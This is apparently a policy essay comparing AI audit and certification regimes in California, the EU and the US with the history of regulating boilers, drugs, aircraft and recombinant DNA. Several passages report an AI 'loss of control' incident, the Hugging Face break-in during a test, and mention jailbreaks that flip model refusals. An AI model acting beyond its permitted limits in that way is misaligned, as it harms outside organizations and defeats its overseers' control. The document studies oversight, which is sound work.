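On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. From 2029, AB 1405 allows only auditors on the state's register to sell audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with California law. An auditor may not have an interest that would impair its objectivity, review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer within the past 12 months. It must keep its reports for ten years. The state can remove an auditor from the register for a violation and refer the case to the attorney general.

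SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors who can demonstrate expertise in AI risk. These auditors, to be called Independent Verification Organizations, will have to report each year on their methods, funding and changes in governance. Developers have a reason to hire one because, if someone sues over harm caused by a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

A court might treat the audit as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, so the developer might pay less after an accident. This would help if only careful developers passed, but if a lenient auditor could provide the same benefit, the law would weaken the threat of lawsuits without making the models safer. The French engineering manual of 1830 contained much the same complaint about boiler owners who followed the rules. California's wording reduces this danger, because a victim can still argue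 that the audit was poor.

On 18 September, after the Hugging Face attack and the companies' pledges, Newsom ordered officials to put the laws into effect about a year sooner. They must publish the criteria for the credential by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Newsom also ordered officials to consult national experts and report by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including placing credentialed auditors inside frontier companies, having them verify the companies' safety reports, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government had checked. If California placed auditors inside the companies, it could decide what embedded evaluators may see, which each company now negotiates for itself.

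### Europe's powers and the White House Accord

The European Union has stronger powers than any American state. Its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. The EU presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

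Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so the rules are closer to American car regulation than to drug approval. Recalls are less effective for AI than for cars. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded or undo an attack that somebody has carried out with the model.

The American federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, use an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the subject. The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

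The Accord may still have had some effect. OpenAI said that its November agreements supported its commitments under the Accord. But a company that has made two promises can measure itself against the easier one, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, which had promised more.

| Arrangement | Who examines the developer? | Must the developer accept it? | Power over a release |
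|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | State officials, mainly through its reports | Yes | None; penalties afterwards |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Yes | None; penalties afterwards |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A registered or credentialed auditor | No | None |
| EU AI Act | The Commission or experts it appoints | Yes, if the Commission decides to evaluate a model | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
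| White House Accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Only by its own promise | None |

### California sues OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026, the same week the company named its assessors. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". According to ITPro, he blamed a culture of putting growth and rapid development ahead of "safety and accountability". No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

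The suit avoids one weakness of liability, because a state can sue even when individual victims have lost too little to bother or do not want to fight a large AI company. It may also reveal evidence that the assessors cannot see. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually question the other's employees under oath and make the other hand over relevant documents, which may include the internal messages that Von Arx wanted evaluators to read.

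But the case concerns incidents that have already happened. It could take years, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced all the models involved. A large penalty would give other developers a reason to be more careful, though only about dangers like those in the case.

### Permits, charters and court orders

Federal proposals range from audits to an outright ban. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, includes audits of frontier developers. Obernolte has long argued that the country needs one national rule instead of many state ones, since a developer sells the same model everywhere. Opponents fear that Congress would replace Illinois's audits and California's reports with something weaker. The effect of an audit requirement would depend on its details, because both a yearly check of a company's paperwork and an embedded team with access to its training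 runs would qualify as audits.

Anthropic has published draft legislation that would let a court block a model in narrow circumstances. The American laws so far give nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. The government would have to persuade a judge, which would protect developers from an official who was merely nervous or hostile. But the government would carry the burden of proof while the developer held most of the evidence. Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because she did not have to prove that it was dangerous. An official seeking a court order would have to show much more than she did, and quickly. The power would be useful mainly if audits or disclosure rules had already given the government the facts.

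Other bills would put the burden on the developer. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an advanced model. A permit of this kind applies to a product, whereas a charter would apply to the whole company, as a bank's does, so officials could set conditions for how it trains and uses models before selling them. That would cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. A ban would forbid some systems regardless of their test results, which makes sense if one believes that no available test could show them to be safe.

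Supporters of these stronger measures argue that the people at risk did not agree to bear that risk, that the worst accidents would cost more than any company could pay, and that a company will not wait for better evidence while its rivals press ahead. Opponents expect delays, costs that only the largest companies can afford, and an advantage for foreign developers. Some also distrust a government with the power to decide which models people may use. Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different dangers. A delay of several months is a lot to accept to prevent an embarrassing answer from a chatbot, but little to accept to prevent an attack on a country's power grid.

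Congress had enacted none of these proposals when Americans voted in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. The old Congress sits until 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. Whichever party leads the new Congress, a bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. His administration has encouraged the companies to regulate themselves, according to ETV Bharat. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal those laws, but it can lead to lawsuits and leave developers unsure which rules will last.

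### Are there enough auditors?

Opponents of compulsory audits argue that nobody is yet qualified to carry them out. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have spent more than a century developing such standards for company accounts, but frontier AI has no agreed list of tests, no accepted pass mark and no professional examination for auditors.

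The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports this objection. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, where they had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that the field lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together. The investigators were among the most experienced people available, and more time would have solved only part of their problem.

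How serious the shortage is depends on what the law requires auditors to do. Apollo is using six people for four months, or two person-years, to study one subject at one company. Doing the same at ten large developers every year would take 20 person-years annually, which a small profession could supply. Mondaq cites a forecast that about 30 models will have passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Examining each model this way would take about 60 person-years for the models forecast by 2027 and more than 400 for those forecast by 2030. If each examination also had to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-improvement, the totals would be four times as large. A yearly audit of each large company is therefore feasible much sooner than approval of every model.

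Supporters reply that requiring audits would help the profession grow, because few people will train as AI auditors, and few investors will fund them, while the work depends on invitations from a handful of companies. Illinois has left about 18 months between signing its law and the first audits, while Underwriters' Laboratories needed nine years to get from its first test report to its first standard. The European code of practice for general-purpose models offers a compromise in which developers are expected to use qualified outside evaluators unless they search and cannot find any. This avoids delaying a model for lack of an evaluator, though developers may not search very hard.

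Accountants could fill some of the gap. AB 1405 treats licensed accounting firms as already meeting some of its rules on independence and reporting. Accountants know how to trace a claim to a record and refuse when a client asks them to soften a report, but they would need technical partners to judge the quality of a test. The profession also has a long history of auditors being lenient with the clients that paid them, and Tom's Hardware reports that some critics cite it as a reason to leave the job to the state. A public body like Britain's AI Security Institute avoids that conflict of interest, but it has to compete for experts with AI companies that can pay far more.

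Standards are beginning to appear. The AI Evaluator Forum has written AEF-1, which sets terms for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency, and the Forum lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing evaluations, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's work with several standards bodies. Developers have valuable experience to contribute, but standards also need some distance from them, because a company that helps to write a standard can steer it towards tests that its own models pass.

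AEF-1 is mostly about how evaluators should work. Readers can use it to judge whether an assessor was independent and saw the right records, but it does not set the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it describes, reported the results honestly and kept the safeguards it promised. Illinois can reasonably require these checks by 2028. A permit system would also need a pass mark, and officials who set one now would have to take it from the companies' own frameworks.

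## What the cases share, where they differ and how far they apply to AI

The figure in brackets after each date in this table is the number of years since first use. A dash marks a step with no clear first date.

| Technology and first use | First voluntary standard | First compulsory inspection | First approval before sale | Who bore the early risk | What prompted the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
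| High-pressure boilers, France (1802) | None before the law | 1823 (21) | 1823 (21) | Attendants, neighbours | Neighbours' fears |
| Factory boilers, Britain (1802) | 1854 (52) | 1902 (100) | — | Workers, neighbours | Decades of explosions |
| Steamboat boilers, US (1816) | 1836 (20) | 1838 (22) | — | Crews, passengers, people on wharves | The *Moselle* explosion |
| Electrical goods, US (1881) | 1898 (17) | Varied by city | By 1973 (92), some workplaces | Householders, fire insurers | Fire losses |
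| Antitoxins, US (about 1895) | None before the law | 1902 (7) | 1902 (7) | Sick children | The deaths of 22 children |
| Other medicines, US (—) | — | 1906 | 1962 | Patients | A campaign, then two drug disasters |
| Cars, US (1890s) | — | 1968 (about 70) | None for safety | Drivers, passengers, pedestrians | A campaign over road deaths |
| Aircraft, US (1903) | 1921 (18) | 1926 (23) | 1927 (24) | Pilots, then passengers | The industry's request |
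| Reactors, US (1942) | 1979 (37) | 1954 (12) | 1954 (12) | Operators, unwarned neighbours | Private ownership |
| Private crewed spacecraft, US (2004) | — | None for those aboard | None for those aboard | Test pilots | The first private flights |
| Driverless cars (2009) | — | — | 2022 (13), EU only | Other road users | Companies' plans to sell them |
| Frontier AI, US and EU (2019) | 2023 (4) | 2026 (7), EU only | None | Other organizations, the public | Warnings of future harm |

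The start dates involve some choice. The count for boilers begins with Trevithick's trial, because high pressure created the danger, and the count for American steamboats begins with the *Washington*'s trial run. Electrical goods start with Edison's lighting of a Manhattan workshop, aircraft with the Wrights' first powered flight, reactors with Fermi's pile, spacecraft with the first private flight into space, and driverless cars with Google's first road tests. Frontier AI starts with GPT-2, the first model that OpenAI held back as too risky to publish in full.

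The order of the steps is more reliable than the number of years between them, because the gaps depend heavily on which starting event and country are chosen. If the count for vaccines and serums began with Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine of 1796, the gap in the table would grow from 7 years to 106. If AI began with ChatGPT in late 2022, its gap would shrink from 7 years to fewer than 4. Britain was certifying aircraft in 1920, seven years before the first American type certificate.

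That order gives little support to the common account that self-testing leads to voluntary standards, then inspection, then approval. Only the American aircraft row has a clear date for every step in the expected order, and its last two steps came within four months of each other. France went straight to approval. The nuclear industry founded its own inspection body 25 years after Congress required licences. American cars have been subject to inspection after sale since 1968 and have not moved on to approval.

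### Four claims about how rules arise

Many of these rules followed disasters, but not all did. Congress regulated steamboats after the *Moselle*, antitoxins after the deaths in St. Louis and New Jersey, and new drugs after Elixir Sulfanilamide. But France regulated boilers before it had had a single boiler accident, and Congress required reactor permits before any private company had built a reactor. Nor does a disaster always lead to a law. Eight years after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the United States has no federal law on the safety of driverless cars. Disasters seem to affect the timing of laws more than their content, because someone had often proposed regulation already. The Franklin Institute had recommended boiler inspection before the *Moselle* exploded, and Senator Kefauver was already promoting his drug bill when the thalidomide scandal broke.

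Steamboat owners and British boiler owners resisted regulation, but American aircraft makers asked for it, and OpenAI endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois. Passengers' inability to judge safety doesn't fully explain the aircraft makers' support, because steamboat passengers couldn't judge it either and the owners still objected. Companies accept rules more readily when the law also gives them something they want. The Act that regulated aviation also gave aircraft makers beacons, and large AI companies would like one set of rules instead of a different set in each state.

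Developers who share the risk have less reason to cheat, but the cases do not show that they test better. Wilbur Wright tested his glider as a kite before he flew on it, while Stockton Rush ignored the lesson of a cracked submersible hull and died in its replacement. Boiler insurers shared the risk more usefully. They risked money on thousands of boilers, so they saw many failures and survived them, whereas a man who dives in his own submersible sees only one hull and does not survive the failure that would teach him most. The boilers that insurers inspected exploded less often than others.

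Developers often keep doing their own testing after certification begins. Drug companies still run their own trials, carmakers certify their own cars, and the FAA delegates some of its work to Boeing's employees. Outsiders have taken over mainly where a test was short and cheap, such as a pressure test on a boiler or a fire test on a sheet of insulation. For longer tests, regulators have usually changed what the developer must do and disclose. After 1955, Cutter Laboratories still tested its own polio vaccine, but it could no longer throw away bad batches without telling anyone.

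### Recombinant DNA: limits before any accident

In the 1970s molecular biologists restricted their own experiments with recombinant DNA before anyone had been hurt. Recombinant DNA is DNA that a scientist has joined from different organisms. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. The scientist cuts a loop open with an enzyme, mixes it with cut DNA from another species, and puts the joined loop back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, dates the first report of the technique to 1972. He adds that the foreign DNA is usually less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own, so the result was still a bacterium rather than an even mix of two species.

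The alarm began in June 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to Fredrickson (1991), *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He and a colleague also drafted a warning letter to two scientific journals but never sent it, as he recalls in Pollack and Cobb (2022), *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* Mertz dropped the experiment. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that she also had wider doubts about genetic engineering.

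In 1973 another of Berg's students and two collaborators put animal DNA into bacteria. The following July a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as creating self-copying DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the second as joining DNA from animal viruses to self-copying DNA. Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the pause, but they are judging their own initiative. The pause also lasted only seven months, and a longer one would have been harder to keep.

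In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk, starting strict and changing as knowledge improved. Scientists could apply this principle before they knew the real danger. The statement described four levels of containment. At the lowest, scientists wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out, and filtered or burned the exhaust air. They were also to use bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory, and to test that they did. The participants ruled out some experiments for the time being, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

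The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976. It had power over the scientists because it paid for most of the work and could withhold its money, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains. Companies that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached a vote in the full House or Senate.

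The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to stop their riskier recombinant DNA work for six months while a board of residents studied it. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of its members had known anything about the subject. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Laypeople could therefore reach a usable judgement on a technical risk when they had enough time and could hear from witnesses.

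Scientists also examined the hazard itself. Experts at a 1977 workshop agreed that inserted DNA could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a cause of disease. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported that DNA from a tumour virus, when injected into mice, was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at starting an infection than the whole virus. Animals that ate small amounts of the DNA did not become infected. These results were reassuring about bare viral DNA, but they could not show what live bacteria carrying that DNA would do.

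The NIH loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. By 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated, and some high schools taught them. Berg and Singer report millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Under the 3/*n* rule, three million experiments without an outbreak would exclude a risk above about one in a million per experiment. That count would miss a slow illness that nobody connected with the research.

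Recombinant DNA research never had a general certification system. The NIH did certify some combinations of bacterium and plasmid, and it approved certain experiments in advance. Companies also voluntarily submitted plans for producing insulin and growth hormone in bulk, and Talbot reports that 51 of them had registered their safety committees by 1983. Regulators still judged the resulting medicines and foods as products.

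Asilomar's history is messier than its reputation suggests. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH when it issued the guidelines, describes about five years of hearings, bills and attempted injunctions afterwards. Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause, and that researchers in San Francisco broke the guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene. Critics have objected that the scientists treated the danger as a technical matter and left out the people the technology might affect. Berg and Singer reply that they deliberately left ethics off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were still speculative. They also count avoiding restrictive national legislation as a benefit, so restraint served the scientists' interests as well as the public's.

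Restraint was easier for these scientists than it is for AI companies. Most of them depended on one public funder, few had anything to sell yet, and they could use mice to test the main danger they feared. AI developers raise their own money and compete for customers, and nobody has an equivalent of the mouse experiments for testing loss of control of an AI system.

### The case for the analogy

People who apply this history to AI usually begin with companies' conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record in other industries. AI companies can answer that they have reputations to protect, but British boiler owners said the same. Companies have also made many honest mistakes, such as Cutter's, so an outside tester is useful even when the company is sincere.

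The history also suggests that measurement has to come before standards. France had to experiment before it could explain its boiler test, and William Merrill tested products for years before his laboratory published a standard. On this view, governments should first make AI developers produce comparable evidence. But measuring first may become an excuse for never setting a limit, especially when the companies own most of the measuring equipment. A regulator can measure and set limits at the same time, as the NIH did when it set strict provisional limits and paid for research that might justify relaxing them.

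The third argument is that sellers gain from trust. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), written for the first international summit on AI safety, argues that regulation of medicines, food and transport helps innovation because it makes people willing to use new products. The cases of the Chicago parents who refused antitoxin and the Brooklyn dealers who bid less for unlisted receptacles support this. But AI developers have found customers quickly without any certificate. They may value one mainly in fields such as medicine and defence, where buyers have to justify their choice to somebody else.

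### The case against it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI has many uses, it is hard to detect, private companies develop it, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes fast and unpredictably. Most of these objections also apply to comparing AI with boilers or drugs.

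The most common objection is speed. METR's estimates of the length of task that AI agents can complete have doubled every few months. If that length doubled every four months, agents could complete tasks more than 20 times as long by the end of the 18 months Illinois has allowed before its first audits. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, calls this the pacing problem and recalls that generative AI largely surprised European officials in late 2022, when they had already spent years working on their AI law.

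Some past regimes were quick, however. Congress licensed antitoxin makers within about seven years, and the NIH issued its guidelines some 16 months after Asilomar. The NIH could revise them every few months because they were grant conditions and needed no vote in Congress. It also mostly loosened them, which meets less opposition than tightening. Legislators could copy this method for AI by putting duties in the statute and leaving the list of tests to officials, but those officials would have to be willing to make the tests harder.

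A second difficulty is that AI products change after approval. Older regimes dealt with a milder version of this by requiring makers of aircraft and labelled fire extinguishers to get permission before altering a design. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions fail. Auditors would combine periodic reviews of a company's management with automatic monitoring of its models and fresh reviews after a major release or incident. The proposal handles deliberate changes fairly well but is weaker against new behaviour by users, who may discover an ability that neither the company nor the auditor knew about.

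Approval before sale also does not prevent harm before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. This is a good objection to copying the last stage of drug regulation, but other regimes start earlier. Reactor builders need permission before they start a reactor, an experimental aircraft must stay in its test area, and the Asilomar rules governed the experiments themselves. The biologists had the advantage of being able to work with a bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory, whereas AI developers often test a model with its safeguards off.

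### Can statistics certify an AI system?

The lack of an agreed measure of safety is a harder problem. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) complain that no major framework for AI, including the EU's AI Act, puts a number on acceptable risk. They also cite research in which small changes in the wording or format of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. A model could therefore pass a test in one format and fail it in another.

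Their remedy borrows from aviation. First, a public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it. Testers then estimate the system's failure rate without examining how it works inside. They take an input that the system classifies correctly, make many small random changes to it, and each time record the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates highest. If these scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical adjustment, the testers can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. They repeat this for many inputs and average the results.

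To say how far the average might be from the truth, the method uses Hoeffding's inequality. For *n* independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is wrong by *t* or more is at most:

*2e^(−2nt²)*

Setting this to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 40 / (2*t*²). For 95% confidence of being within one percentage point, testers need about 18,400 inputs. To come within one in a billion, the size of aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, they would need nearly two billion billion inputs. Averaging therefore cannot certify an AI system to the aviation standard. A claim of very rare failure for any single input would rest on the far end of the bell curve, where the testers have no observations.

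The method works well within its limits. On small neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, its estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. Levy and Perl demonstrate it on an automatic braking system, which has a fairly clear job and range of inputs. They concede that the bell curve does not always fit, for instance when language models read misspelled text. The method also excludes deliberate attacks, which is a large gap for frontier models because criminals searching for a jailbreak do not make random changes.

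A certificate's value also depends on the specification being right. Levy and Perl write that no recorded airliner crash has resulted from a failure of software certified under aviation's main software standard. But the MCAS software on the 737 MAX behaved as specified, and the specification contributed to crashes that killed 346 people.

### Harm too large to learn from

Boiler inspectors, drug regulators and aircraft designers all learned from accidents that their societies survived. If the first serious AI accident could kill millions of people, nobody can wait for a record of accidents before setting safety limits. Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1940s. They designed for the worst accident they could imagine, but this approach did not let them estimate how likely it was.

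A partial reply is that smaller failures often come first, as at the Ohio reactor before Three Mile Island. The break-in at Hugging Face may have been such a warning. Warnings help only if companies must report them and if the catastrophe resembles them, and neither is certain for AI. This objection is the hardest to answer from history. But it also weakens the case for leaving developers alone until there is proof of danger, since that proof might be the catastrophe itself.

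### Choosing the analogy to fit the conclusion

Writers on AI can be accused, with some justification, of choosing analogies to fit conclusions they already hold. Those who want AI licences can cite the FDA, those who trust scientists can cite Asilomar, and those who want companies left alone can cite private spaceflight. The Malackowskis, who sell AI assurance, propose Underwriters Laboratories as the model. Anthropic compares the evaluators it invites to bank examiners, although a bank cannot refuse its examiners.

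People can draw conflicting lessons from the same history. Hatz reports that one researcher found limited or ambiguous success in the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret. Another concluded from Soviet spying that the secrets of powerful AI would leak too, and a third study warned that secrecy itself damages trust. Hatz included only works that explicitly use the nuclear case, so her review cannot show how many people considered the comparison and dropped it.

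She argues that analogies can be useful without a close match. They can supply concepts, show which policies have failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. One example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. It failed, but it shows that governments have seriously considered such an arrangement. This is a good defence of analogies as a source of ideas, but not as a way to predict that a policy will work for AI. That requires showing that whatever made the policy work before is present again.

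The same suspicion applies to the table at the start of the section. Most of its rows cover American cases, and most of its technologies killed people, so it probably overstates how often strict rules prove necessary. Recombinant DNA, which was feared but turned out to be harmless, corrects this a little. There may be other such technologies that historians of regulation have had no reason to study.

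### The phases that writers expect

Brundage and colleagues come closest to giving a timetable for AI, which they base on their four levels of assurance. In their Carnegie report on California's law, Singer and colleagues propose starting with disclosure. Levy and Perl's two stages are more a proposal for how certification should work than a forecast of how it will.

| Who sets out the phases | What should happen | Position in December 2026 |
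|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | AAL-1 audits for all frontier developers | Some limited outside evaluations, mostly by invitation |
| | AAL-2 for the leading developers soon | METR's team at Anthropic comes close |
| | AAL-3 and AAL-4 once they are feasible | Not begun |
| Singer and colleagues | Developers publish evidence and officials check it | Under way in California; New York follows in January 2027 |
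| | Governments write firmer rules from that evidence | Illinois has passed an audit law but audits start in 2028 |
| Levy and Perl | An authority sets an acceptable failure rate | Not done for frontier models |
| | Testers certify systems against it | Not done for frontier models |

Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee AI auditors, with power to withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for auditors of company accounts. California's planned register is a modest start. The researchers suggest that governments could speed up progress by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy, much as the US Army once refused to pay for an aeroplane until it had passed its trials.

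Schiff doubts that any one path is settled. He compares AI with the regimes for aviation (the strictest), climate change, organic food and open-source software, and treats them as models that governments might choose between or combine. He also notes that preferences for central control can swing back and forth. The older cases show such swings. France abolished its boiler thickness rule after 37 years, the NIH exempted most of the research it had once restricted, and the FAA returned to Boeing the powers it had taken away. AI had its own reversal in February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

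Levy and Perl report that China has required security assessments since 2023 for generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and they find that its rules mainly concern political discourse. China imposed these checks before it had a private auditing profession or a disaster because its government already knew what it wanted to prevent. American and European officials worry more about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and they have not yet agreed on how much of each risk to accept from a model.
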